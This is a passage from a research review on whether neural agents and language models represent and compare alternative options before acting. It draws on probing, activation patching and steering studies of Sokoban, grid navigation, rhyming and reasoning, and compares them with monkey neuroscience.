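There is less evidence from other designs. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a ResNet, a network that has no memory between moves. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) also describe a causal plan representation in a ResNet, but most of their other main findings did not hold for that network. Bush and colleagues also have preliminary probing results from a DRC that plays Mini PacMan, a simple maze game with food and ghosts. Neither case is very different from a DRC playing Sokoban, since ResNets also process images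 with kernels and Mini PacMan also takes place on a grid. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

Researchers also have to guess what to probe for. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it formed plans, without showing them Bush and colleagues' paper, which Chung had also worked on. In the most successful set-up, the agents rediscovered an average of 8.33 of the paper's 11 main findings. They did better on the probing results than on how plans form or on interventions, and they missed that plans grow from both ends. The paper may have been in their training data, but other systems built on the same language models recovered less than a fifth of the findings. Du and Chung attribute part of that failure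 to the systems' early choice of unsuitable probing targets, which hindered their later work on planning and interventions.

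## Plans and rejected alternatives in language models

Unlike the Sokoban network, a language model has no board-shaped memory in which researchers can look for a plan. It receives a maze as a string of text, and the activations at any one token may encode the maze, the instructions or the grammar of the next sentence. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, which allowed Arghal and colleagues to compare GPT-OSS-20B's activations before and after it wrote its reasoning.

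### Navigating a grid in text

The model's input was the whole grid, with one token per square. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 and from open spaces to dense mazes. The researchers counted a move as correct if it lay on a shortest path to the goal. On average, 97.3% of moves were correct on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model doesn't seem to depend on quirks of particular layouts.

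The useless key affected the model's behavior even when fetching it required no detour. On grids with two equally short paths, one with a key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without a key.

### A blurred map

Arghal and colleagues decoded the model's map of the grid from activations at the tokens that separate the prompt from the model's reply. They trained a probe to predict, from these activations and the coordinates of one square, whether that square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. Applying the probe to every square produced the map.

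A non-linear probe with 1,024 hidden units classified about 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% on 11×11 grids. A linear probe managed only 39.1% on 11×11 grids, according to the paper. (Arghal and colleagues give 31.6% on their conference poster.) They conclude that the model stores the map non-linearly, but the design of the linear probe is enough to explain its failure. Its score for "goal" at the square (x, y) has the form

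score = w · h + u × x + v × y + b

Within one grid, the activations h are the same for every square, so only the coordinates can make one square score higher than another. A square's coordinates add the same amount to its score in every grid, so the linear probe always gives its highest "goal" score to the same square. The same limitation stops a linear probe from combining a scene with a robot's body when a network stores the two separately. Training a separate linear probe for each square would be a fairer test.

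The non-linear map is imprecise because the probe tended to mark several squares around the right one. On 11×11 grids, it found 83% of the goals, but only 15% of the squares it labelled as the goal were correct. The square it rated most likely was on average less than two steps from the true position, even on the largest grids.

The probe recognised between 67% and 83% of wall squares, depending on the size of the grid. This is too imprecise to determine the available moves, which depend on the agent's exact position and which of the four neighbouring squares are walls. The model's moves were mostly correct, so it probably gets more exact information from somewhere else, such as the text of the grid.

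### Do the moves fit the map?

A model with a mistaken map could choose a move that is wrong on the real grid but optimal on its map. Arghal and colleagues therefore worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded one. This share was 88.4% on fairly open grids and 37.4% in the densest mazes.

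The researchers conclude that many failures come from inaccurate representations of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The 57.9% figure is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the model's moves fit the real grid better than they fit the decoded map. About 87% of moves were optimal on the real grid. Moves that were wrong on the decoded map were usually right on the real grid (86.6% of the time on the smallest grids and 61.1% on the largest). The decoded map must be missing information that the model uses.

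Arghal and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from reducing a blurred position to a single square. When they considered several likely positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. However, considering more positions also gives each move more chances to count as optimal, and there are only four moves. A useful control would repeat the comparison with maps that are equally blurred but have errors in random places. If those maps also made half of the wrong moves look optimal, the 57.9% would be weak evidence of what the model represents.

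### Decoding ten moves at once

The researchers also trained a small transformer to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. They trained it on 3,000 runs and tested it on 300, using activations recorded just before or just after the reasoning.

Most language models are *autoregressive*, meaning that they predict each token from the ones before it. An autoregressive decoder could predict "right" from the activations, then add two more moves to the right because paths often continue straight. It would produce a plausible plan even if the activations contained only the first move. Arghal and colleagues' decoder instead predicts all ten moves at once, so it can't base later moves on earlier predictions.

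This precaution doesn't remove every shortcut. If the activations show only that the goal is up and to the right, the decoder can still learn that "right, right, up, up" is a likely path. The researchers checked for this by comparing decoders with one, two and four layers. They reasoned that a larger decoder should do better if it were solving the maze itself, but the four-layer decoder had no consistent advantage. This is some evidence that the decoder wasn't solving the maze, although a larger decoder might also fail to do better because it overfitted the 3,000 training runs.

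The two-layer decoder predicted the next move correctly in 66.5% of runs from activations after reasoning and 41.5% from activations before it, compared with 25% for random guessing. Longer sequences counted as correct only if every move was right. Activations after reasoning gave better results for up to four moves, but those before reasoning did better for five or more. From the activations before reasoning, the decoder predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of runs and the first seven in 3.8%. Random guessing would get five moves right only 0.1% of the time, but a decoder that could extract the rough direction of the goal should easily beat that.

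The decoded map's accuracy also fell from 75% to 60% after reasoning. Arghal and colleagues take the two results together as a sign that reasoning shifts the activations from representing the general layout and longer plans towards representing the next move.

None of this shows that the model represents its options, because the decoder's labels are the moves the model went on to make. To test whether it does, researchers could label each direction as open or blocked, train a probe on activations from before the reasoning, and test it on the open directions the model didn't take.

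### Why patching had so little effect

To test whether the model uses the decoded information, Arghal and colleagues patched activations between pairs of 7×7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal and had no optimal move in common. None of the 456 single-layer patches changed the model's move, including some at the tokens from which the probes had decoded the map and the plan.

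Patching all layers at once changed the model's move, but only at the grid tokens or the last token before the answer. Neither result shows that the decoded map or plan guides the model, because patching the grid tokens at every layer is much like showing the model a different grid, and patching the last token is much like replacing its answer.

The single-layer result doesn't rule out that the representations have some influence. The original grid remains in the text, so after a patch changes one layer at one token, the model can still get the correct positions from the grid when it processes later tokens. The researchers think the information is spread across layers.

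### Two candidate rhymes

Poetry provides a stronger case for represented alternatives, since a poet writing a rhyming line has a reason to choose its last word early. In 2025 Anthropic examined how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers broke the model's activations down into *features*, which are patterns that each tend to respond to one concept. At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" much more often, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The earlier words in the line changed too, since "like a" leads naturally to "rabbit" but not to "habit". Adding the features for "green" could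 make the line end in that word, even though it doesn't rhyme. When the researchers added the features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time.

This is closer to a representation of available options than anything in the grid experiments. The representation of "habit" was active even though the model went on to write "rabbit". The next token was the first word of the line, so "habit" wasn't active merely as a candidate for the next token.

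The experiment doesn't show that the model compared the two words. Perhaps both were active because they rhyme with "grab it", and the model used the stronger one. In that case, suppressing "rabbit" would leave "habit" as the strongest candidate even if the model never predicted what line either word would lead to. Researchers could test this by keeping the same two candidates but changing the poem's topic so that "habit" makes the better line. If the model compares them, "habit" should become stronger before the line begins.

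Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the plan?* that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, and that other researchers can't reproduce it independently.

### When does a future word count as a plan?

Suppose a model always writes the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, but writing them takes no planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use this example to argue that decoding a future word is not enough. They require a representation of the word that meets two conditions:

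- *Forward planning*: it causes the model to write that word later.
- *Backward planning*: it causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin" before it writes "is". Removing that representation might stop the model from writing "Austin", which would satisfy the first condition. But a model can predict "is" without knowing the capital, so the second condition probably fails.

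Hanna and Ameisen tested both conditions with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" rather than "a", a model must already represent "accountant" in its activations. They studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The smallest two always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

At the word "is", the largest model had active features for "accountant". Switching off such features made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five on failed examples made it more likely. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, presumably because "a" is the default. The effect on "an" depended mostly on intermediate features that promote the article, since most of it disappeared when the researchers boosted the "accountant" features but held all the others fixed. This is evidence against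 the explanation that the "accountant" features simply resemble the output for "an".

This is good evidence that a later word affects an earlier choice. But like the moves decoded in Sokoban, the features represent what the model is going to do. They represent "accountant" but not the other professions it might have named.

### How far ahead do models plan their rhymes?

Hanna and Ameisen found that when completing couplets, the Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom planned far ahead. Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

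They gave the models first lines from ten families of rhymes, such as "-ing" and "-ight". To steer a model from one family to another, they subtracted the model's average activations at the ends of lines in the first family from its average in the second. They then added 1.5 times this difference at a single token near the end of the first line. In one example, Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering, and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards "-ight".

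To check whether the earlier words led up to the rhyme, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. Without the first line, the model had nothing to rhyme with, but it still chose words from the intended rhyme family more often than chance, and steering changed which family it favoured. Steering must therefore have affected the middle of the line as well as its end.

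But the steering may not have changed a plan. For most of the models, it worked only at the last word of the first line. Changing the activations there might change which sound the model tries to rhyme with when it later attends to that word. A person who misheard "wing" as "white" would also write a different second line, whether or not they planned it in advance.

Steering at the line break is more informative, since the word to rhyme with comes before it. Maar and colleagues found a strong effect there only for Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, found something similar using linear probes and patching. The probes could decode the future rhyme at the line break in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, with better results in larger models, but patching showed that only Gemma 3 27B relied on this information.

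Maar and colleagues also traced the effect in Gemma 2 9B to two attention heads that carry information from the end of the first line. In four examples, copying only these heads' activations from a steered run recovered 59% to 93% of the steering effect. The heads mattered mainly near the end of the second line. This timing helps reconcile the two 2026 papers, because a model that starts preparing for its rhyme a few words before the end would pass Maar and colleagues' test without planning the whole line.

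### Predicting the whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for plans on a larger scale in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*. They trained small non-linear probes on activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes did better than chance at predicting features of the coming response, including its length, the number of reasoning steps, which animal would appear in a story and which answer the model would give after explaining itself. They also worked to some extent on new datasets.

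The probes also predicted a response's length much better than the models did when asked to estimate it. Later in a response, the probes' accuracy on the choice of animal fell and then rose again. Dong and colleagues interpret this as an early overview followed by more local writing.

The term "response planning" may overstate these results. A reader can predict that a question about why oceans matter needs a longer answer than one about the boiling point of water, without planning either answer. Similarly, a story that begins in a garden makes some animals more likely than others. The probes may have detected properties of the prompt that influence the response. Hanna and Ameisen criticise the work for treating successful probing as planning, and Dong and colleagues say they have not established whether the decoded information influences what the model writes.

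Dong and colleagues' labels also leave out the alternatives. They generated one response per prompt by taking the most likely token at each step, so if "parrot" was only slightly more likely than "owl", the label was still just "parrot". They suggest training probes to predict the distribution over many sampled responses instead.

### The road not taken

*Forking paths analysis* provides labels of this kind. The method comes from *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024). Researchers stop a response at some token, substitute other likely tokens and let the model continue many times from each. They then calculate how likely each final answer is at that point:

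o(answer) = Σ p(token) × P(answer | token)

The probability of an answer is a sum over the possible next tokens. Suppose a model working on a percentage problem will write "profit" with probability 0.6 and "loss" with probability 0.4. If it reaches answer B 90% of the time after "profit" and 5% of the time after "loss", the probability of B is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56. Once the model has written "loss", that probability falls to 0.05. GPT-3.5 showed similarly sudden changes in many of the tasks the researchers gave it.

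Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, tested whether a model's activations contain this distribution. They trained linear probes to predict it from the activations of Llama 3.2 3B as the model reasoned through ten multiple-choice maths questions. They measured error by KL divergence, which is 0 when the predicted distribution matches the real one exactly. The probes' error was 0.11, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer.

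Much of this success could come from the text, since reasoning that has just calculated a loss hints at a particular answer. To test this, Zur and colleagues ran the same text through a second model, Gemma 2 2B, and trained a probe on its activations. This probe's error was 0.19, which suggests that the written reasoning contains most of the information and that Llama's own activations add a little more.

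The remaining gap is only suggestive. Gemma 2 2B is a smaller model and may have extracted less from the text. The researchers also held out individual tokens for testing rather than whole questions. Neighbouring tokens usually have similar distributions, so a probe could do well by identifying roughly where a token falls in a response already used in training.

They also steered Llama towards answers it would not otherwise have given. In one example, the correct answer was a 3% profit, but the model answered a 3% loss. Steering it towards the correct answer worked fairly well before the model wrote the word "loss", but almost never worked afterwards. This fits the idea that an alternative remains available until the model commits to an answer. But it would also happen if the word "loss" in the text outweighed the steering.

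A distribution over answers describes the outcomes of a model's options more than the options themselves. It averages over the possible continuations, so it doesn't show which continuation leads to which answer. A model's activations could encode a probability of 0.56 for answer B without representing "profit" and "loss" as separate options. To test whether they do represent these options, researchers could train a probe to predict the answer that would follow each token, using activations from before the model writes either one.

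### What a model can afford to forget

A system that only needs to act well has little use for a complete picture of its situation. Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, use a theory from reinforcement learning to describe how much it can discard. They ask when a representation may treat two situations, s₁ and s₂, as the same:

| What the representation keeps | When it may merge s₁ and s₂ |
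|---|---|
| How the world works | Every action has the same reward and leads to equivalent states |
| The value of every action | Q\*(s₁, a) = Q\*(s₂, a) for every action a |
| The best action | π\*(s₁) = π\*(s₂) |

Here Q\*(s, a) is the highest total reward that the system can expect after taking action a in situation s, and π\*(s) is the best action.

Suppose going left reaches the goal in three steps on each of two grids, while going right takes five steps on the first grid and runs into a wall on the second. A representation that keeps only the best action can treat the grids as the same, because left is best on both, but one that keeps the value of every action has to distinguish them. A model can therefore act perfectly even if its activations contain no information about the rejected actions for a probe to detect.

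Li, Cao and Cheung tested what information language models keep while doing a text-based task. In the task, an agent moves along a row of containers, picking up objects and putting them down until they match a target arrangement. Llama 2 13B succeeded 3% of the time when given only examples in its prompt, and 88% of the time after further training on the task. Models that did the task well tended to keep the information they needed to complete it rather than a more general description of the world. Models that performed almost at random kept little of either.

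The researchers conclude that the successful models preserve information about how actions affect task completion. This information could well cover actions the models reject. For example, to keep the value of every action, a model has to track what the agent is holding and what is in the nearest container, because these determine what the agent can put down or pick up. A probe for the value of each action would test this more directly, as long as it did well on actions the model didn't choose.

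### Options written in the reasoning

When a model reasons in text, it can list its options. It might write that it could go up or left, that up leads to a dead end, and that it will therefore go left. A probe trained on activations after this passage could find all four components, but it may only be detecting what the text contains.

This affects the comparison between Arghal and colleagues' results before and after reasoning. They report that GPT-OSS-20B has usually settled on its move by the end of its reasoning, with the chosen action's probability close to 1. The next move is then unsurprisingly easier to decode. The 41.5% result from before reasoning is lower but more informative about what the model computes internally.

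Zur and colleagues' second model is one way to measure how much the text reveals. Researchers could also delete "up" from the written list. If a probe still detected "up" as an option, the model might be representing the open square itself.

The options a model writes out may be real options. If it lists moves with a consequence and a verdict for each, and the list determines its choice, it is carrying out a Could/Would/Should algorithm in text. Maar and colleagues call a plan *explicit* when it appears in the model's output and *implicit* when it is only in the activations. An explicit plan can be read without a probe, but it can be misleading. Maar and colleagues recount that when researchers bias models towards a wrong answer, the models often write reasoning that justifies it. In such cases the answer came first, and any alternatives in the text had little influence on it.

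To test whether a model's choice depends on its written comparison of the options, a researcher could edit the assessment of one option, for instance to say that the path upwards is clear and short, and let the model continue. If the choice depends on the comparison, it should change.

Reasoning in text also makes a failed probe harder to interpret. A model can write about "up" in one sentence and "left" in the next, so its activations may never need to represent both at once. A probe at a single token would miss alternatives that are represented one after another.

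### Whose options are they?

The options represented in a language model's activations may belong to a character, such as a burglar in a story the model is reading. When a model writes such a story, its own options are the sentences it could write, including one in which the burglar gives up and goes home.

Dong and colleagues' stories illustrate the difference. The model, as the writer, chooses between a parrot and an owl. Once the parrot is in the story, whether it can fly out of its cage is a fact about the parrot.

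The distinction is less clear in the grid experiments. Arghal and colleagues tell GPT-OSS-20B in the prompt that it is "controlling an agent", which is marked on the grid by a letter. The available moves belong to that agent, and they are the model's options only because a program carries out the move the model outputs. If the researchers had instead asked which way somebody else would go, the model might have computed much the same map and route.

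Researchers could test this using a grid with two figures, one controlled by the model and one by the user. They would arrange the walls so that the two figures have different moves available, then swap who controls which figure without changing the grid. A probe for what a particular figure can do should give the same results after the swap, while a probe for what the model can do should switch from one figure's moves to the other's.

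The same problem arises when a model gives advice. If a user asks which of three jobs to accept, a probe might find all three jobs in the activations, with a score for each. But the model can't accept any of them. It can recommend one, ask for more information or decline to choose. To separate the user's options from the model's, researchers could keep the jobs the same and vary what the model may do. For example, in half of the conversations they could instruct the model not to make a recommendation, varying the wording of the instruction.

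## Comparing options before choosing

To choose by comparison, a system must rank its options, and the ranking must determine what it does. A language model asked to recommend one of three jobs might represent all three in its activations, with a score for each, and still recommend one for reasons unrelated to the scores. Neuroscientists have looked for both the ranking and its effect on choice in monkeys, using much the same decoding methods as probing studies. Few people doubt that monkeys deliberate, so studying their brains is a good way to learn what decoding can show when deliberation is probably there to find.

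### Two reaches at once?

In *Neural Mechanisms for Interacting with a World Full of Action Choices*, Cisek and Kalaska (2010) review an experiment they published in 2005. A monkey saw two targets in opposite directions. The targets vanished, and after a delay a coloured cue showed which one was correct. The monkey could reach for it only after the cue appeared.

Meanwhile, the researchers recorded neurons in the dorsal premotor cortex, an area that helps prepare arm movements. Many neurons there fire most before a reach in one particular direction. The original paper, *Neural correlates of reaching decisions in dorsal premotor cortex* (2005), reports that 43% of these direction-tuned neurons fired if either target lay near their preferred direction. Together they produced one signal for each possible reach, and both signals lasted until the cue. The signal for the correct target then grew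 and the other faded. The neurons responded to the targets after about 70 milliseconds, and their activity began to predict the monkey's choice 110 to 130 milliseconds after the cue. It predicted the choice even when the monkey chose wrongly.

The monkey seemed to prepare both reaches before the cue, rather than just remembering where the targets were and planning a reach afterward. Cisek and Kalaska suggest that neurons with different preferred directions inhibit one another until one reach is selected, much as the channels for "down" and "right" do in the Sokoban network.

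This looks like good evidence for options and selection. It provides little evidence about evaluation, because the cue showed the monkey which reach to make, so the monkey didn't need to work out which was better.

Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018), in *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task*, challenged the evidence that monkeys plan two reaches at once. Cisek and Kalaska had recorded neurons one at a time and averaged each neuron's activity over many trials. Suppose a neuron that prefers left fires 30 times a second when the monkey plans to go left, and 10 times otherwise. If the monkey plans left on a quarter of trials and right on the rest, the neuron's average is 15. The average for a similar neuron that prefers right is 25. Both averages are above 10, so the monkey appears to plan both reaches at once, even though it plans only one on each trial.

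Dekleva and colleagues avoided averaging by recording more than 100 neurons at once in each of two monkeys. For each trial, they measured how closely the activity resembled the usual pattern for each of the two reaches, and combined these measurements into an index of whether both patterns were present. In simulations of a brain that planned both reaches, the index exceeded 0.2 for 84% of the activity in one monkey and 87% in the other. In the real two-target trials, the figures were 6% and 3%, close to the 3% and 1% for trials with a single target. However, when they averaged their data as Cisek and Kalaska had, they also seemed to find two plans.

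The single plans also predicted behaviour. On trials with no cue, the monkeys had to guess, and they usually reached for the target they had first planned. On trials with a cue, over 90% of their mistakes came from sticking with the first plan or going back to it after the cue.

Both sets of results may hold for the monkeys studied. Dekleva and colleagues acknowledge that their task required no memorisation and involved little time pressure, and that longer training might produce double plans. But their simulations show that averaging can make a biased guess look like a pair of options, and the same could happen with a neural network. If a network represented only "left" in some mazes and only "down" in similar ones, an average over the mazes would suggest that it represents both. Researchers can check this more easily in a network than in a monkey, because they can record every activation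 on a single run.

Even a reliable signal in premotor cortex may come from a decision made elsewhere. *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex* notes that motor areas reflect the momentary state of a decision but may not be where the brain makes it.

### Alternating between two values

Better evidence of evaluation comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes. Rich and Wallis (2016), in *Decoding subjective decisions from orbitofrontal cortex*, had monkeys choose between pictures that stood for rewards of different sizes. They used trials with one picture to train a decoder to identify the pattern of activity for each value, then applied it moment by moment while the monkey chose between two. Within a single choice, the decoded value alternated between those of the two pictures, and the way it alternated predicted whether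 the monkey would decide quickly or vacillate.

Rich and Wallis decoded individual choices, so averaging across choices can't explain the alternation. Their result also suggests that a brain can consider two options without representing both values at the same moment. A probe of a single moment could therefore miss one of them, and the same could happen in a model that reasons in text.

The alternation might only reflect the monkey's attention shifting from one picture to the other, so it doesn't prove that the monkey compared their values. In *Gaze-centered gating, reactivation, and reevaluation of economic value in orbitofrontal cortex*, two macaques saw two risky offers one after the other on opposite sides of a screen. When the screen was empty, they often looked back at where the offers had been. Orbitofrontal activity then reflected the value of the offer that had appeared where they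 were looking, even if it was the earlier of the two. The longer they looked at one place, the more likely they were to choose the offer that had been there. Variations in the activity also correlated with their later choice, so looking back seems to have prompted the monkeys to evaluate the offer again.

A signal that depends on both options' values is a more direct sign of comparison. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, also showed monkeys two options in sequence. When the second appeared, many neurons encoded the difference between the two values, V(second) − V(first).

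According to *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex can bias or disrupt economic decisions. Neuroscience News' *New Insight Into How Brain Neurons Influence Choices* describes one of these experiments, by Ballesta, Shi and colleagues. A weak current raised the value of an individual offer and made the monkey more likely to choose it, while a strong current made choices more erratic. The weak-current result is more informative because almost any damage could make choices erratic.

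*Tracking of dynamic neural representations during goal-directed action* (Lageman, Kikumoto and colleagues, 2025) reports tracking a joint neural code for a goal, an action and its outcome, using electrodes on the scalp. Participants first learned which location produced which picture. They then moved a white square sideways or vertically to produce a picture with a required feature, such as a circle. The results are preliminary, from five of a planned 40 participants, and concern the action a person took, not the one they rejected.

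### Values that designers built in

Artificial networks can also contain a value for each alternative. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes a DeepMind agent that learned to play games in a simulated three-dimensional world called XLand. A goal in XLand could list several ways to succeed, such as holding a purple sphere or a yellow one. The agent predicted the reward it would get for pursuing each one until the end of the game.

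The design uses a simple fact about such goals:

V(whole goal) ≥ max V(way i)

An agent that can meet a goal in any of three ways can always do at least as well as it would using the best of them. Part of the network therefore calculated a value for each way of meeting the goal and another for the goal as a whole. If the value of one way exceeded the estimate for the whole goal, the network switched to the internal state associated with that way.

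In one game, the agent could earn reward in several ways, including putting a black pyramid on an orange floor or next to a yellow sphere. At first it had not seen the sphere, and the floor option had the highest value. When the sphere came into view about 2.5 seconds into the game, the value of putting the pyramid beside it rose sharply, and the agent took the pyramid there instead.

The designers gave each value its own output, so this isn't evidence that networks learn to compare alternatives by themselves. The alternatives are also results the agent could aim for, such as putting the pyramid by the sphere, rather than moves it could make now. The agent still has to find a route.

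Stooke and colleagues also changed the agent's goal partway through a game, which had never happened in training. Across 500 tasks, the agent then did almost exactly as well as when its internal state was reset and it started on the new goal afresh. This is good behavioural evidence that the agent's actions depended on its current goal, but it doesn't show how the agent chose individual movements.

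### Moving the cheese inside a network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studied a network without built-in values. The network moved a mouse through mazes to find cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares. When researchers later put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes found it but often went to the top-right corner instead.

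The researchers found eleven channels about halfway through the network that tracked where the cheese was. By editing these channels, they could draw the mouse towards a square they chose, sometimes by changing a single activation. In a post about the paper, Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) report that editing all the cheese channels worked best and editing just one worked least well. They also found that the mouse was harder to redirect to squares far from the path to the top-right corner.

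Turner also describes a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations for a maze with cheese and for the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector made the mouse ignore the cheese, and adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the mouse to that corner. The two interventions could be combined.

The cheese channels could represent either the mouse's goal or its belief about where the cheese is. If somebody convinced you that your keys were in the kitchen, you would go there, but your desire for the keys would not have changed. Editing the channels has much the same effect as moving the cheese, so it fits either interpretation. The corner is more interesting because the network seems to be drawn to two places, and something must determine which one it goes to.

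*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* looked near the network's output, where many channels seemed to encode a recommended direction. When the cheese was outside its usual region, these channels often pointed towards the top-right corner instead. The network may already have chosen between the cheese and the corner by this stage. To find a comparison, researchers would have to look in earlier layers for a separate value for each path at a junction where one path leads to the cheese and another to the corner.

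### When the goal isn't in the activations

An attempt to redirect an agent in Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, had less success. The agent, a transformer with about 5 million parameters, earned rewards for achievements, many of which depended on others. For instance, it needed a crafting table to make a pickaxe, and wood to make the table. The researcher expected the agent to represent these intermediate goals, and trained linear probes to predict its next achievement, the next items it would gather and craft, and the next square it would interact with.

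The probes were accurate, but so were baseline probes of the raw input, since the agent's surroundings and inventory often make it obvious what to do next. If it has no wood and is standing by a tree, it will probably gather wood. Steering with the probes' vectors didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

The researcher then trained copies of the agent further on new rewards, such as one given only for killing cows, while penalising large changes to the weights. Copying only the most-changed weights back into the original agent made it do as well on the new task as the retrained copy. This took between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights, depending on the task. Copying the weights for two tasks together usually made the agent pursue both.

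The researcher interpreted these weights as adjustable reflexes rather than a general planning process that could be aimed at any goal. For example, the copied weights might strengthen a tendency to attack a nearby cow. The experiment doesn't show that the weights encoded a preference about cows beforehand, since training can create a tendency as well as strengthen one. But it suggests that probing might fail because an agent's preferences may be spread through the weights that connect what it sees to what it does, without appearing as a separate score when it acts.

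The failure is also limited to linear probes and to the goals the researcher thought of. The labels covered only what the agent did next, not the alternatives it rejected.

### Value signals in language models

Recent work has found signals in language models that resemble the values used in reinforcement learning. *The Value Axis* (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a paragraph to edit and a hidden criterion to discover, such as "include a dash". After each attempt, the model was told only whether it had met the criterion. From these conversations, the paper extracted a direction in the activations that indicated whether the model was on the right track.

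The direction also worked outside the guessing game. On coding problems, it distinguished correct code from code with errors, and steering along it changed how confident the model was. Steering towards higher value made the model justify its answers less, for example by writing fewer comments in its code.

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a few numbers in a model's activations predict how likely its current reasoning is to succeed. On average, they do this better than the confidence the model states in words. Other numbers predict the *temporal-difference error*, which measures whether the latest step turned out better or worse than expected:

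δ = r + γ × V(s′) − V(s)

V(s) and V(s′) are the estimated values before and after the step, r is any reward received during it, and γ is a factor between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards.

Neither signal is a ranking of options. V(s) is one number for the model's present situation, whereas a ranking needs a number Q(s, a) for each action a. These experiments show that the model can detect when things are going badly, which might lead it to try something else. They don't show it comparing options, which it could do by predicting where each one leads and estimating the value of that outcome.

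*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg, 2026) comes closer to testing a choice. Berg used steering to attach a positive or negative pattern of activations to one of two otherwise meaningless "zones". He then turned the steering off and let the model choose a zone. The choice shifted with the pattern in all seven open-weight models he tested, which came from five families.

Steering changed what the models wrote about each zone, and those words accounted for part of the effect on the later choice. But the choice still shifted when Berg kept all the words the same and varied only the *KV cache*, the stored results of earlier computation that attention heads use when processing later tokens. Stronger steering produced a larger shift. A model trained only to predict text showed almost none of this effect. It emerged during direct preference optimisation, which trains models to favour preferred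 responses over rejected ones.

Berg's result is the best evidence so far that a hidden value attached to an option can affect which option a language model chooses. But Berg assigned those values himself, so the result doesn't show that models normally assign such values to their options. When he gave a model tools to steer itself, it regularly removed a negative state he had imposed but didn't tend to give itself a positive one.

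A quantity that can be decoded from a model's activations can have almost no effect on its output. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found a direction in Llama 3.1 70B that tracks the entropy of the model's output, or how uncertain it is about the next token. The researchers steered this direction towards target values from 0 to 0.93. If the model used the direction to set its uncertainty, the actual entropy should have changed by about as much, but it changed by only 0.04 in chats and 0.06 in ordinary web text. Steering a related direction for surprise changed the entropy by roughly the expected amount.

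### Raising the value of a rejected option

To test whether a network compares options before choosing, researchers could find an option that it represents as available but doesn't choose, then raise that option's decoded value. If the network compares options, it should now choose this one, and its representation of which options are available should stay the same.

In the maze example used earlier, the agent could go left towards the goal or down into a dead end. Suppose probes decode a value of 0.8 for left and 0.3 for down. If the agent chooses by comparing these values, raising the value for down to 0.6 should leave it going left, but raising it to 1.0 should make it go down. Raising both values by the same amount should not change its choice. If the agent instead chooses at random in proportion to the values, the probability of going down should rise smoothly as the value for down increases.

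The researchers need a vector v that changes one thing at a time. If each w is the list of weights in a linear probe, v should satisfy

w(value of down) · v = 0.7
w(value of left) · v = 0
w(a is available) · v = 0 for every move a
w(next move is down) · v = 0

The third condition ensures that the edit doesn't open or close any path. Researchers should also check this at later layers, in case the network changes its representation of the open paths in response to the edit. The last condition guards against pushing the agent downwards directly. The representation of the next move should change only after the edited layer, as a result of the new value.

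With thousands of activations, there will usually be a vector that distinguishes value from choice, unless the network represents both in the same way. The two can be separate in brains: *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* (Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues, 2020) found distinct patterns of neural activity for them in monkeys weighing costs against benefits.

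The edit also has to come before the network chooses an action, because a later edit could fail to change the choice even if the network had compared its options. The choice may happen earlier than it seems, since *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) examines decisions that reasoning models encode before they begin to reason.

Even if the agent does go down, the "value" may be only a tendency to go down that happened to match the probe's labels. Researchers could rule this out by changing the value before the network is told which output selects which option. With a language model, they could describe two plans, raise the value of the less attractive one, and only then reveal which letter selects each plan. If the model chose that plan, a tendency to type "B" couldn't explain the choice, because the letters had no assigned meaning when the value was changed. Researchers could also raise the value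 of a blocked move. A network that checks which moves are available before comparing their values should still not choose it.

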